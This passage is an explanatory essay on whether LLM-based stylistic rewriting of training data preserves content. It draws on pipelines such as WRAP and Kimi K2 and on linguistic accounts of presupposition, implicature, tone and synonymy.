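# Whether stylistic rewriting of training data can be content-neutral

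## What stylistic rewriting of training data is, and three meanings of "content-neutral"

Stylistic rewriting of training data means replacing a language model's training texts with versions that are meant to say the same thing in a different style. For example, it might turn an untidy web page into an encyclopedia entry, or a curt answer into a friendly one. The rewriter is usually another language model following a short written instruction. Developers generally want to change the style but not the content, and they consider the rewriting content-neutral if it does that. "Content" here can refer to the claims a text makes, the conclusions a reader may draw from it, or what a model ends up learning from it, and rewriting can preserve one of these while changing another.

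### How a model learns from text

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters to better predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often questions paired with good answers, so that it does a particular job or responds in a particular manner.

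The usual objective is the same in both phases. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, write it as follows, for token sequences $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ drawn from a dataset $D$ and a model with parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, and training reduces the sum. Every token has equal weight, whether it is part of a drug's name, the word "probably" or an exclamation mark, and the formula does not separate content from style. If a model learns the two separately, it does so because of regularities in the text and the way it generalises.

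### Why developers rewrite

The largest rewriting projects are a response to a shortage of good documents, since a model trained on the same document many times starts to memorise its wording. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution that most later projects build on. Its method, WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), uses a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase pages from C4, a public collection of scraped web text, in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, encyclopedic, scholarly and abstruse, and question-and-answer. The team capped passages at 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when paraphrased. They then mixed rewritten and original text in equal parts so that the trained model could still handle typos and messy text. Pretraining was about three times faster. They stated explicitly that rewriting adds no new knowledge and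 only helps a model absorb what is already there.

The practice has since grown by orders of magnitude. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project rephrased two trillion tokens, and releases FinePhrase, a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a language model earlier in the process, where it follows a written specification to turn raw HTML into training text or discard the page.

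Studies disagree on how much rewritten text to use. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With a mixture containing one third rephrased text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports its best results with 50 percent rewritten text, and Niklaus and colleagues report theirs with 60 to 80 percent.

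In fine-tuning, the purpose is more often to give a model a particular voice. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses prompts to make a model's answers playful, empathetic, authoritative, witty, casual or nurturing, among other styles. A model trained on those answers should pick up the voice.

Developers also rewrite answers to make them follow written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises its own draft using a list of principles and revises it, and developers then fine-tune a model on the revisions. This rewriting is meant to change content that breaks a principle, so the question of neutrality applies only to the rest of the answer, which goes through the same rewriter.

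### The Kimi K2 pipeline

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, used a more elaborate descendant of WRAP for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), by the company's Kimi Team, sets out the procedure for knowledge-heavy text:

1. Engineers write a range of prompts that ask for different styles and different perspectives, and a large language model rewrites the source text under them.
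2. Long documents go through in segments. The pipeline splits the text while preserving some context, the rewriter works through the segments in order, and the pipeline joins the results into one passage. Language models tend to keep their outputs short, so a long document rewritten in one go would lose material.
3. A fidelity check compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source before the text goes into training.

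Moonshot rewrote each corpus at most twice. For mathematics, it rewrote documents as "learning notes" and translated foreign-language material into English. The team describes the fidelity check as an initial quality control, and lists factual accuracy and hallucination (fluent but made-up content) among the problems to solve before the approach can be extended to other kinds of sources.

### What the prompts ask the rewriter to keep

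Many rewriting prompts explicitly forbid changing the facts. One that Pulivarthi and colleagues took from earlier work includes the instruction "Do not remove, alter, or add any factual information" and also protects names, dates, numbers and direct quotations. A prompt from Nemotron-CC includes "Do not add or alter details". Other prompts have no such instruction. The WRAP prompts specify "a paraphrase of the same", which leaves the rewriter to decide what a paraphrase must preserve, and the empathy prompt in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* specifies only an empathetic and caring style.

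Even the strict prompts are strict mainly about facts that can be looked up. Pulivarthi and colleagues used nine variants, all under the same promise. In one, the rewriter has to reverse the order of the sentences. In another, it has to give small details the same weight as the main points. A rewriter could follow the second instruction exactly, keep every fact, and still leave readers with a different idea of what the original author thought important.

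Yu and Xiong (2025) argue in *RePro* that prompts alone may not preserve meaning and structure faithfully, and they trained a small rewriter with explicit rewards for staying close to the source text.

### The chosen style changes what pretraining achieves

Stylistic rewriting of training data changes a model's scores on knowledge tests, and the size of the change depends on the style. One might expect the scores to stay about the same if rewriting changed only how the text was written.

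Maini and colleagues trained models on the same C4 pages with different rewrites added. On five tests of specialised knowledge, the model with no rewrites averaged 42.4, the one with encyclopedic rewrites 40.8, and the one with question-and-answer rewrites 45.0. About three quarters of the gap between the two styles comes from a single biomedical test, so its size is unreliable, but the question-and-answer model also scored higher than the encyclopedic one on eight tests of general understanding (48.4 against 46.7). The tests consist largely of questions, so some of this advantage probably comes from practice with the format.

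Niklaus and colleagues varied only the prompt, keeping the source documents and the rewriter fixed. Average scores over twelve benchmarks ranged from 11.81 to 15.31. The top-scoring prompt turns documents into mathematical word problems with worked solutions, which adds new content. Comparing two prompts that both forbid additions is fairer. "Distill", a prompt for a condensed paraphrase, scored 13.17. "Extract Knowledge", a prompt for textbook-like prose, scored 11.81, almost the same as the unrewritten documents at 11.82. Scores varied by at most about half a point across random seeds, so the gap between the two prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. But style may not explain all of it, because "Extract Knowledge" also includes an instruction to ignore passages without useful facts.

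The Kimi K2 experiment is cleaner because it compares training on a text with training on rewritings of the same text. The team trained an early version of the model on wiki text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. After ten passes over the original, the model answered 23.76 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 27.39 percent correctly after ten passes over a single rewriting, and 28.94 percent after one pass over each of ten rewritings.

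An experiment by Pulivarthi and colleagues makes it unlikely that facts added by the rewriter explain the whole effect. They trained a model on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies, so the rewriter could not have drawn on outside knowledge of them. Accuracy on questions about the companies was 13.6 percent after training on the originals and 27.4 percent with ten times as much paraphrased text. Masking random tokens in the original input, without paraphrasing, gave 27.6 percent. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from never training on exactly the same input twice, and little from better prose.

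Scores can also fall. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) rewrote Portuguese web documents in four styles modelled on WRAP's and continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on the rewrites. With good source documents, the overall score rose by 3.4 points, but the general knowledge score was lower with rewrites (44.8) than without (48.2). They suspect that rewriting sometimes distorted facts. They ran each condition only once, so this result is only suggestive.

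### Three kinds of neutrality

Claim-level neutrality holds when the rewritten text makes the same literal claims as the original, so that anything that would make one false would also make the other false. It is the least demanding of the three meanings, but rewrites can still fail to meet it. In one sample output from Maini and colleagues, a survey notice promises that answers "will be saved anonymously", while the encyclopedic version promises to keep them confidential, which would allow the researcher to know who gave them. In another, the original burger recipe breaks off before the cooking, but the rewrite includes cooking times. Corrections also violate claim-level neutrality, even when they are welcome, because they change the original claims. Models trained on WRAP rewrites did markedly better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the team tentatively attributes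 this to the rewriter correcting errors.

Reader-level neutrality holds when a reader may draw the same conclusions from both versions. Take this pair:

- *The engineers replaced the valve. The pump failed.*
- *The pump failed. The engineers replaced the valve.*

Both versions make the same literal claims, and neither states which event came first or whether one led to the other. But a reader of the original will suspect that the new valve caused the problem, while a reader of the rewritten version will assume that the new valve was the repair. A prompt that reverses sentence order, like the one above, can produce this change, and a fact-by-fact check would find nothing missing.

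Learner-level neutrality concerns the trained model: a model trained on the rewritten text should differ from one trained on the original only in style. To state it exactly, let $D$ be a dataset and $R(D)$ the dataset that results from rewriting every document in it. Train the same initial model in the same way on each, and call the results $M_D$ and $M_{R(D)}$. Let $Q$ be a set of questions, and write $M(q)$ for a model's answer to question $q$. Let $\sigma$ be a procedure that sets style aside and keeps only the content of an answer, and let $d$ measure how far apart two contents are. The rewriting $R$ is learner-level neutral on $D$, with respect to $Q$ and within tolerance $e$, if

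$$d\big(\sigma(M_D(q)),\ \sigma(M_{R(D)}(q))\big) \le e \quad \text{for every } q \in Q.$$

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so in practice one compares many sampled answers to each question and not a single pair.

The definition leaves three things to choose, and each can determine whether a rewriting counts as neutral. Neutrality depends on $Q$, because a rewriting might leave answers about chemistry unchanged but shift answers about medical risk, and only questions about medical risk would reveal the shift. The procedure $\sigma$ requires first deciding what counts as style. A rewriting that removes "I'm fairly sure" everywhere may pass if the phrase counts as style, but fails if it counts as content. The tolerance $e$ cannot sensibly be zero, because training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives somewhat different models. The repeated runs by Niklaus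 and colleagues suggest how to set a minimum. Changing the seed moved their average score by 0.16 to 0.49 points, while adding rewritten data moved it by 4.71 to 5.23 points. An effect smaller than the seed noise can't be distinguished from neutrality, at least with a handful of runs. Average scores are only a rough guide, though, since two models can reach the same average while getting different questions right.

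By this definition the Kimi K2 rewriting was not neutral, and Moonshot did not want it to be, because the goal was a model that knew more. Developers who rewrite pretraining data typically want the claims to stay the same but the trained model to change. Those who rewrite answers to give a model a voice also want to preserve the claims, but they want nothing about the model to change except its voice. This is a much stricter requirement, even though they may use the same kind of prompt.

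The valve and pump examples show that a rewrite can be neutral in its claims without being neutral for a reader. A rewrite that is neutral for a reader may still not be neutral for a model trained on it, because a reader judges one document, while a model learns from patterns across all of them. Niklaus and colleagues had several small models write word problems from web pages. Of 10,000 outputs from one of them, Qwen 3, 7,619 opened with the same label, "Problem:". Nobody reading one of those outputs would object to the label. Another model, SmolLM2, followed the instructions less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68 percent of its outputs had complete solutions. Yet its text was far more varied, and models trained on it scored higher. The same applies to fine-tuning for warmth. A kind phrase that changes nothing in one answer becomes a habit when it is repeated over thousands of answers,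 and the model may carry that habit into situations the dataset never covered.

Passing the learner-level test also does not show that the rewriting preserved each text's content. One survey notice that replaces anonymity with confidentiality will hardly change a model trained on billions of tokens, and even if it did, the test would miss the error if $Q$ contained no question about surveys. Tests of the trained model and content-preservation measures that compare a text with its rewriting therefore cannot replace each other.

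## The layers of meaning in a sentence, and which of them a paraphrase keeps

Linguists and philosophers of language distinguish several layers in what a sentence conveys, from its literal claims to its tone, and have tests for most of them. A paraphrase can keep one layer and change another. This sentence, from an invented report on a medical trial, contains all of the main layers:

*Researchers tested the drug on 200 adults; some patients stopped taking it and developed headaches, but the researchers did not find any liver damage.*

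### Literal claims and what follows from them

The propositional content of the sentence is the set of conditions under which it is true. It is true only if the researchers tested the drug on 200 adults, at least one patient stopped taking it and developed headaches, and the researchers did not find liver damage.

An entailment is a claim that must be true if the sentence is true, such as "Someone in the trial had headaches". A sentence entails a claim if asserting the sentence while denying the claim is a contradiction. By this test, saying that researchers "did not find any liver damage" does not entail "The drug does not damage the liver", because they may have missed the damage. A rewriter that changes the original wording to "the drug caused no liver damage" has therefore added a claim.

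### Presupposition

The phrase "stopped taking it" takes for granted, or presupposes, that the patients had been taking the drug. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it still holds when the sentence is negated, turned into a question or put in an if-clause. "The patient did not stop taking the drug", "Did the patient stop taking the drug?" and "If the patient stopped taking the drug, her doctor should know" all suggest that she had been taking it, although none of them implies that she stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a common definition in which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever either the first or its negation is true.

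Ordinary words trigger presuppositions. The encyclopedia's examples include "stop" and "continue", clauses that begin with "before" or "after", and definite descriptions such as "the prime minister". Replacing "any" with "the" can therefore change what a sentence presupposes. Researchers who "did not find any liver damage" may have examined healthy livers, but if they "did not find the liver damage", there was damage and they missed it.

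Negation alone is not a reliable test. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, as "The pie is tasty" does, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. The encyclopedia therefore recommends trying several constructions. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, describes another test in a teaching handout. Someone who answers "Sam quit smoking" with "No, he didn't" still accepts that Sam used to smoke. To dispute that, a listener has to interrupt with something like "Hey, wait a minute".

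A rewriter can also state a presupposition explicitly, as in "The patients had been taking the drug, and some of them stopped". Whether this preserves the literal claims depends on an old disagreement. Bertrand Russell held that "The king of France is bald" is false if France has no king, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. If Russell's view extends to "stop", the two versions are true and false in the same circumstances. On Strawson's view, if the patients never took the drug, the explicit version is false but the original is neither true nor false.

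### Conventional implicature

The word "but" in the trial sentence suggests a contrast between the headaches and the lack of liver damage. Replacing it with "and" would remove the contrast without changing the circumstances in which the sentence is true. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) called this kind of suggestion a conventional implicature, because it comes from the conventional meaning of a word. His example is "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". The speaker is committed to the view that bravery follows from being English, but Grice did not want to call the remark strictly false if it doesn't follow.

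The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* adds "even", "too", "still" and "yet" to the list, along with descriptions set off by commas. A speaker who knows that Ravel was French and says "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music" misleads people without clearly stating a falsehood, whereas "Ravel was a Spaniard and wrote Spanish-style music" is plainly false. A rewriter could easily turn either sentence into the other, since they differ only in grammar and have the same entailments.

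The standard test is whether the speaker can take the implicature back. "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music, but he wasn't a Spaniard" makes no sense. Potts made the stronger claim in 2005 that nobody can use such a sentence with its conventional meaning without conveying the implicature. Irony is a counterexample. A critic who writes "Trump, the stable genius, started a trade war" uses the phrase with its ordinary meaning but conveys the opposite. A rewriter that took the phrase at face value would attribute to the critic a view the critic was mocking.

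The line between conventional implicature and presupposition is not sharp. The encyclopedia's two entries classify "stop" differently, and its *Notes to Implicature* says that many authors use "conventional implicature" so narrowly that it coincides with presupposition in the everyday sense.

### Conversational implicature

Readers of the trial sentence will assume that not all the patients stopped taking the drug and developed headaches. The sentence does not entail this, and no word in it means "not all". Grice explained such inferences by assuming that people generally try to be cooperative when they talk. He set out several maxims that cooperative speakers follow, and two of them are enough here: be as informative as the situation requires (a maxim of Quantity), and don't say things for which you lack adequate evidence (a maxim of Quality). To keep the derivation short, take just the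 claim that some patients stopped taking the drug. A reader could reason as follows:

1. The author wrote that some patients stopped taking the drug.
2. "All the patients stopped taking the drug" would have been more informative, hardly any longer, and of obvious interest to readers.
3. Nothing suggests that the author is being uncooperative, so the author must have had a reason not to make the stronger claim.
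4. Either the stronger claim is false or the author lacks evidence for it. The researchers followed all the patients, so the author probably has the evidence.
5. The author therefore believes that not all the patients stopped, expects readers to work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.

Step 4 relies on background knowledge. If the author were a journalist who had spoken to just a few patients, readers could conclude only that the journalist didn't know whether all the patients had stopped. In a similar case from Grice, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller can infer that the speaker doesn't know which town.

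The test for a conversational implicature is whether a writer can cancel it without contradiction. "Some patients stopped taking the drug" implicates that not all of them did, but a writer can coherently add "in fact, all of them did." The sentence also presupposes that those patients had been taking the drug, so adding "in fact, none of them had ever taken it" makes it incoherent.

Critics object that Grice's reasoning yields implications that readers do not normally draw. "Several patients stopped taking the drug" is also more informative than "some patients", so by the same steps a writer who says "some" would be denying "several". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the derivation looks convincing only because we already know its conclusion. If so, the maxims cannot be applied mechanically to list what a passage implies, and anyone checking a rewrite has to rely partly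 on a competent reader's judgement.

Grice also concluded that readers work out most conversational implicatures from what the author said and the context, not from the exact wording, so a paraphrase should keep them. "A number of patients discontinued the drug" and "Some patients stopped taking the drug" both suggest that not all of them did. On this view, a rewriter that preserves the literal claims and the context will automatically preserve most conversational implicatures.

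The exceptions come from the maxims of Manner, which require speakers to be clear, brief and orderly. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home". Because the reviewer didn't just write "sang", readers will conclude that the performance was dreadful. In an example from the linguist Laurence Horn, "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she did something unusual, while "She stopped the machine" suggests that she pressed the usual button.

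This does not happen with every long-winded phrase. The philosopher Wayne Davis points out that "adult female horse" often implies nothing more than "mare" does. The surrounding style probably matters too, because readers of a document that is verbose throughout have little reason to look for a special meaning in one verbose phrase. The risk is greater when a rewriter makes a few sentences elaborate and leaves the rest plain.

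### Tone

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) separated the thought a sentence expresses, which can be true or false, from its "colouring". "That cur howled all night" and "That dog howled all night" express the same thought, but "cur" brings a scruffy, unpleasant animal to mind. Frege also put the difference between "but" and "and" outside the thought, so many scholars see colouring as a forerunner of conventional implicature. Others think it is purely subjective. Sander (2018), in *Two Misconstruals of Frege's Theory of Colouring*, rejects both readings and divides Frege's examples into aesthetic colourings, hints that communicate something, and colourings that communicate nothing.

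Tone has to be identified by elimination, because it has no test of its own. If a rewording leaves the literal claims, presuppositions and implicatures unchanged and a careful reader still notices a difference, the difference is one of tone. Replacing "patients" with "folks" in the trial sentence changes little besides tone, since readers already know that the people were taking part in a medical trial.

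### One trial sentence, rewritten six ways

Each row of the table changes the trial sentence in one way and leaves the rest alone. An ellipsis stands for unchanged text.

| Rewriting | New wording | Layer that changes | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | "The drug was tested on 200 adults by researchers; …" | None that the tests detect | True in the same circumstances, with the same presuppositions and implicatures |
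| "Did not find" to "failed to find" | "… but the researchers failed to find any liver damage." | Presupposition and tone | "Did not fail to find" still suggests that someone looked for damage or expected it |
| "Some" to "not all" | "… not all patients stopped taking it and developed headaches …" | Propositional content and conversational implicature | If all of them did, the original is true and the rewrite false |
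| Reordered clauses | "… some patients developed headaches and stopped taking it …" | Conversational implicature | The author could add "though not necessarily in that order" |
| Friendlier tone | "… some folks stopped taking it and got headaches, but thankfully the researchers did not find any liver damage." | Tone and conventional implicature | Replying "That's not true" does not deny the relief in "thankfully" |
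| Shorter | "Researchers tested the drug on 200 adults and did not find any liver damage." | Propositional content and conversational implicature | The headaches are missing, and readers will assume that there was nothing else to report |

The passive version is the safest of the six, and Frege held that changing active to passive leaves the thought untouched. Putting the drug before the researchers may shift a reader's attention, but none of the tests detects this. The passive version preserves the content only if it keeps "by researchers", because dropping those words removes a claim. Sentences with two quantities need more care. "Every doctor examined a patient" naturally allows a different patient for each doctor, while "A patient was examined by every doctor" suggests that they all saw the same one.

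Replacing "did not find" with "failed to find" can change what a sentence implies. "Fail" behaves much like a presupposition trigger, though it is not on the encyclopedia's list, which is only a sample. "The researchers did not find any damage because they didn't look for it" is a natural sentence, but changing "did not find" to "failed to find" makes it sound like an accusation. In a medical report, "failed" also hints that there was damage to find.

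Replacing "some" with "not all" swaps the claim and the implicature. The original claims that at least one patient had the problem and suggests that at least one did not, while the rewrite claims that at least one did not and only suggests that any did. A hurried reader will get the same picture from both, but only the rewrite would be true if no patient had the problem.

Reordering the clauses has the most serious medical consequences. In the original, the headaches look like a withdrawal symptom, so a doctor might reduce the dose gradually. In the rewrite, they look like a side effect that made the patients stop taking the drug. According to the encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature*, sentences with "and" usually suggest temporal order.

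If the original is true, the shorter version is true too, but it misleads by omission. A reader told only about the liver will assume that the researchers saw no other notable problems. Grice's best-known example works the same way: a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance, which implies that he is no good at philosophy. The shortened sentence would pass a check that only tests whether the source supports each claim in the rewrite.

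### Paraphrase types

Computer scientists who study paraphrase usually use a looser standard than these tests. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. His borderline cases include "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which say nearly the same thing about one animal, although someone who dislikes chihuahuas need not dislike dogs. Another is "Can you pass the salt?" and "Please pass me the salt", a question and a request that are interchangeable at the dinner table. Wahle argues that most systems only label whether two texts are paraphrases, without showing which changes led to that label. He proposes sorting the changes into paraphrase types, each covering one kind of linguistic operation.

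Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can carry out these operations on request. They asked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite sentences using one of ten types at a time, with four prompting methods and a fine-tuned version of the model. Fifteen students then judged the 500 results, with one student assigned to each. The model made the requested change most reliably in these types:

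- changing the order of words or clauses (82 percent)
- rewording a whole phrase so that no word matches a single word in the original (82 percent)
- replacing a word with a near-synonym (78 percent).

It was much less reliable in these:

- changing a word's part of speech, as when "a smiling policeman" becomes a policeman who "smiled" (46 percent)
- moving material into or out of a subordinate clause (38 percent)
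- exchanging a compact construction for a more spelled-out one, or the reverse, as with "the drug's effects" and "the effects of the drug" (34 percent).

The team thinks some changes are easier because they are mostly local, while the harder ones require adjustments elsewhere in the sentence. A much smaller Llama model showed a similar pattern. The success rates measure how often the model made the requested kind of change, so 34 percent does not mean that it lost the meaning in the other 66 percent. It most often failed by making a different kind of change, and only 17 percent of the failures altered the meaning. Current models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably do better on all ten types.

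The study's instructions for annotators are more relevant to content-neutrality because they show what researchers accept as "approximately the same meaning". One approved example shortens "About 120 potential jurors" to "The jurors", which removes the number and the fact that they were only potential jurors. Another changes "Apple noted" to "Apple said", although only "noted" presents Apple's statement as true. A third replaces a claim about where "the largest gains" occurred with the claim that prices, orders, inventories and exports increased.

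Adding and deleting words is one of the ten types. In one sample output of this type, the model inserted "on June 10" into a sentence that contained no date. A rewriter trained on data like this may treat such changes as ordinary paraphrase even when its prompt forbids new facts.

The type of a change does not determine which layer it affects. Moving "yesterday" to the front of a sentence is harmless, but a change of order reversed the medical story in the trial example. Even punctuation can alter a literal claim. "The patients, who stopped taking the drug, recovered" means that all the patients stopped and recovered. Without the commas, the sentence is only about the patients who stopped. A list of permitted types of change would therefore not guarantee that a rewriter preserved the content, though it would help a checker decide where to look.

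### Whether implicature and tone belong to a text's content

Philosophers disagree about whether a rewrite that changes only implicature or tone changes the text's content. Grice's view implies that it does not. An implicature can be false when the statement is true, so he concluded that it is "not carried by what is said, but only by the saying". The way people judge lies supports him. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers "I have to work". If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has misled him, but most people would not call her answer a lie. The same answer to "What are you doing today?" would suggest nothing about the party, which is a good reason to attribute the suggestion to the occasion and not to the sentence. Frege similarly separated tone from the part of a sentence that can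 be true or false, which was the only part that mattered to him as a logician.

There are several arguments for the opposite view. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Implicature*, the linguist Gennaro Chierchia and colleagues treat "not all" as part of the conventional meaning of sentences with "some", a proposal that Bart Geurts has criticised. Robyn Carston, also a linguist, argues that what a speaker states explicitly often goes beyond the words. When someone says that Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped, listeners understand that she jumped off it. They understand the same thing in "If Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped ...", although the speaker doesn't assert that she jumped. If "off the cliff" were only an implicature of asserting that she jumped, it is hard to see how it could affect the truth of this sentence.

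Carston's argument applies to the trial example. "If patients stop taking the drug and develop headaches, doctors should reduce the dose gradually" is sensible advice only if the headaches come second, so the order seems to be part of the advice. Davis replies that the speaker says one thing with the whole conditional and means something more specific, so there is no implicature inside it. He also notes that many implicatures do not survive inside a conditional. For example, "If Bill got some problems wrong, he might have gotten them all ..." would be absurd if "some" meant "some but not all".

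The same dispute arises over numbers. Horn originally held that "Peter has one child" means that he has at least one, and that "exactly one" is an implicature. On that view, a rewriter that changes "three patients" to "exactly three patients" adds a claim. Carston holds that speakers can use such a sentence to state either meaning, so the rewriter may only be spelling out what the author stated. Horn now doubts that numbers behave like "some" and "all".

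The case for treating tone as content is strongest for moral vocabulary. *Can Frege's Farbung Help Explain the Meaning of Ethical Terms?* proposes that one variety of Frege's colouring is part of what ethical words mean. If so, a rewriter that softens "cruel" to "harsh" changes part of the meaning, even if both words apply to the same acts.

These arguments support different boundaries between what a sentence states and what it implies. Cancellation is good evidence that "not all" is not part of the literal meaning of "some", while Carston's conditionals make a reasonable case that temporal order can be part of what a speaker states. Davis holds that what a speaker implicates depends on the speaker's intentions. This is hard to apply when a language model does the rewriting, because the original author did not choose the new wording and it is unclear whether the model has intentions of the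 relevant kind. Readers will still draw inferences from the wording as if a person had chosen it.

The dispute therefore affects how to classify a change more than whether to worry about it. Reordering the headache clause violates claim-level neutrality if the order of events is part of what the author stated, but only reader-level neutrality if the order is an implicature. Either way, the rewritten report leads a doctor to a different view of what the drug does.

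## Whether two different wordings can be fully equivalent

A sceptic can argue that every rewording changes what readers learn, as reordering the headache clause did, however careful the rewriter is. The argument has three premises:

1. Readers or models can detect any difference of wording.
2. A speaker's choice between wordings carries information.
3. Whatever carries usable information is content.

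A rewriter replaces the author's words with others. Someone can detect the change, the new wording carries different information from the old, and that information is content, so no rewriting is content-neutral. If this is right, better prompts and stricter fidelity checks can only affect which content a rewrite changes.

### Whether exact synonyms exist

The premise that differences in wording can be detected is nearly trivial for a language model, because different words reach it as different tokens. People notice less. Jacqueline Sachs (1967) played recorded passages to listeners and tested whether they could tell a sentence they had heard from an altered version. Right after the sentence, they noticed most alterations. After another 80 syllables, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance when the only change was from active to passive. This doesn't refute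 the sceptic, because the wording may have influenced listeners before they forgot it.

The sceptic's case would be stronger if a difference in wording always brought a difference in meaning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that it does in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). He wanted to explain meaning without appealing to ideas in the mind or to merely possible objects, so he began with a word's extension, the set of things it applies to. "Centaur" and "unicorn" differ in meaning but have the same extension, since neither applies to anything. Goodman therefore looked at compounds too. "Centaur-picture" applies to different pictures from "unicorn-picture". He proposed that two words have the same meaning only if they have the same extension and so do all their matching compounds.

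No two words pass this test. For example, the phrase "a doctor that is not a physician" is a doctor-description but not a physician-description, so the compounds "doctor-description" and "physician-description" have different extensions. A similar phrase will distinguish any other pair of words.

The obvious reply is that we call the phrase a doctor-description only because it contains the word "doctor", so Goodman's argument shows only that the two words are different words. Goodman himself concluded only that likeness of meaning comes in degrees, and that when people say two terms mean the same, they usually mean the terms are alike enough for their conversation.

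Benson Mates raised a harder problem in *Synonymity* (1950). Compare these two sentences:

- *Nobody doubts that whoever believes the course lasts a fortnight believes the course lasts a fortnight.*
- *Nobody doubts that whoever believes the course lasts a fortnight believes the course lasts two weeks.*

The version that repeats "a fortnight" is surely true. The version that ends with "two weeks" is false if even one person has the doubt, and some cautious philosopher might. If synonyms can replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true, then "a fortnight" and "two weeks" are not synonyms, and the same argument works for other pairs. *On glasses half full or half empty* (Caamaño-Alegre, 2021) describes a simpler case from the philosopher of economics Ivan Moscati. Someone may reasonably believe that a quantity is no greater than 2 without believing that it is no greater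 than the 12th root of 4096, although these are the same number.

Replacing a term with a synonym can make a report of what someone thinks or says misleading, and such reports are common in training data. For example, a rewriter aiming for a more formal style might change "The patient believes she has high blood pressure" to "The patient believes she has hypertension". If the patient has never heard the word "hypertension", a doctor who reads the rewritten note may overestimate how much she understands.

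Rudolf Carnap, whose theory Mates was criticising, had tried to define synonymy strictly. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), he noted that "7 is greater than 3" and "2 + 5 is greater than 3" are logically equivalent but built from different parts. He called two sentences intensionally isomorphic if they have the same structure and each part is logically equivalent to its counterpart. Mates's puzzle arises even for sentences related in this way. Carnap replied in 1954 that agreeing with a sentence is only evidence of belief. Someone who accepts "a fortnight" and hesitates over "two weeks" may therefore have a single belief and be unsure about the words. *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955) also offers a way around Goodman's problem. In it, Carnap argued that a linguist can find out what a word means by asking speakers about imaginary cases as well as real ones. This method distinguishes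 "centaur" from "unicorn" without mentioning pictures, and it lets "doctor" and "physician" count as synonyms if speakers apply them to the same imaginary people.

Many linguists have also doubted that two forms can mean exactly the same thing. Dwight Bolinger argued in *Meaning and Form* (1977) that languages naturally tend to have one form for each meaning. Adele Goldberg's version, in *Constructions* (1995), is that constructions with different syntax must differ in semantics or pragmatics. For example, "She sent a package to the border" is fine, but "She sent the border a package" is odd unless "the border" refers to the people working there, because the second construction implies a recipient.

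Goldberg's principle allows two wordings to make the same claim, because she counts differences in emphasis and register (how formal or casual the language is) as pragmatic differences. "She sent a package to Tom" and "She sent Tom a package" can differ in emphasis and still make exactly the same claim. The principle therefore predicts that a casual version of a formal text will differ in register, which is what the developer asked for, but it gives no reason to expect the claims to change.

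In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy use the term "quasi-paraphrase" for wordings that convey approximately the same meaning, and treat these as the normal case instead of requiring exact synonymy. This is sensible for most purposes, but some of the annotators' examples stretch "approximately" too far.

So we probably can't expect two wordings to be interchangeable in every sentence. But the sentences where good synonyms can't be swapped are mostly about words or beliefs, and in other sentences a rewriter can often keep the claims intact. The sceptic needs a reason to think that word choice affects what readers learn even when the claims stay the same.

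### Logical equivalence and information equivalence

Psychologists who study framing provide such a reason. A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to equivalent descriptions, as when they rate beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than beef labeled "25% fat". Psychologists long regarded this as irrational because if either description is true, so is the other, and a sensible person should respond to both in the same way.

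Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to a decision from the speaker's use of one instead of the other. People do not pick descriptions at random, so logically equivalent descriptions may not be information equivalent.

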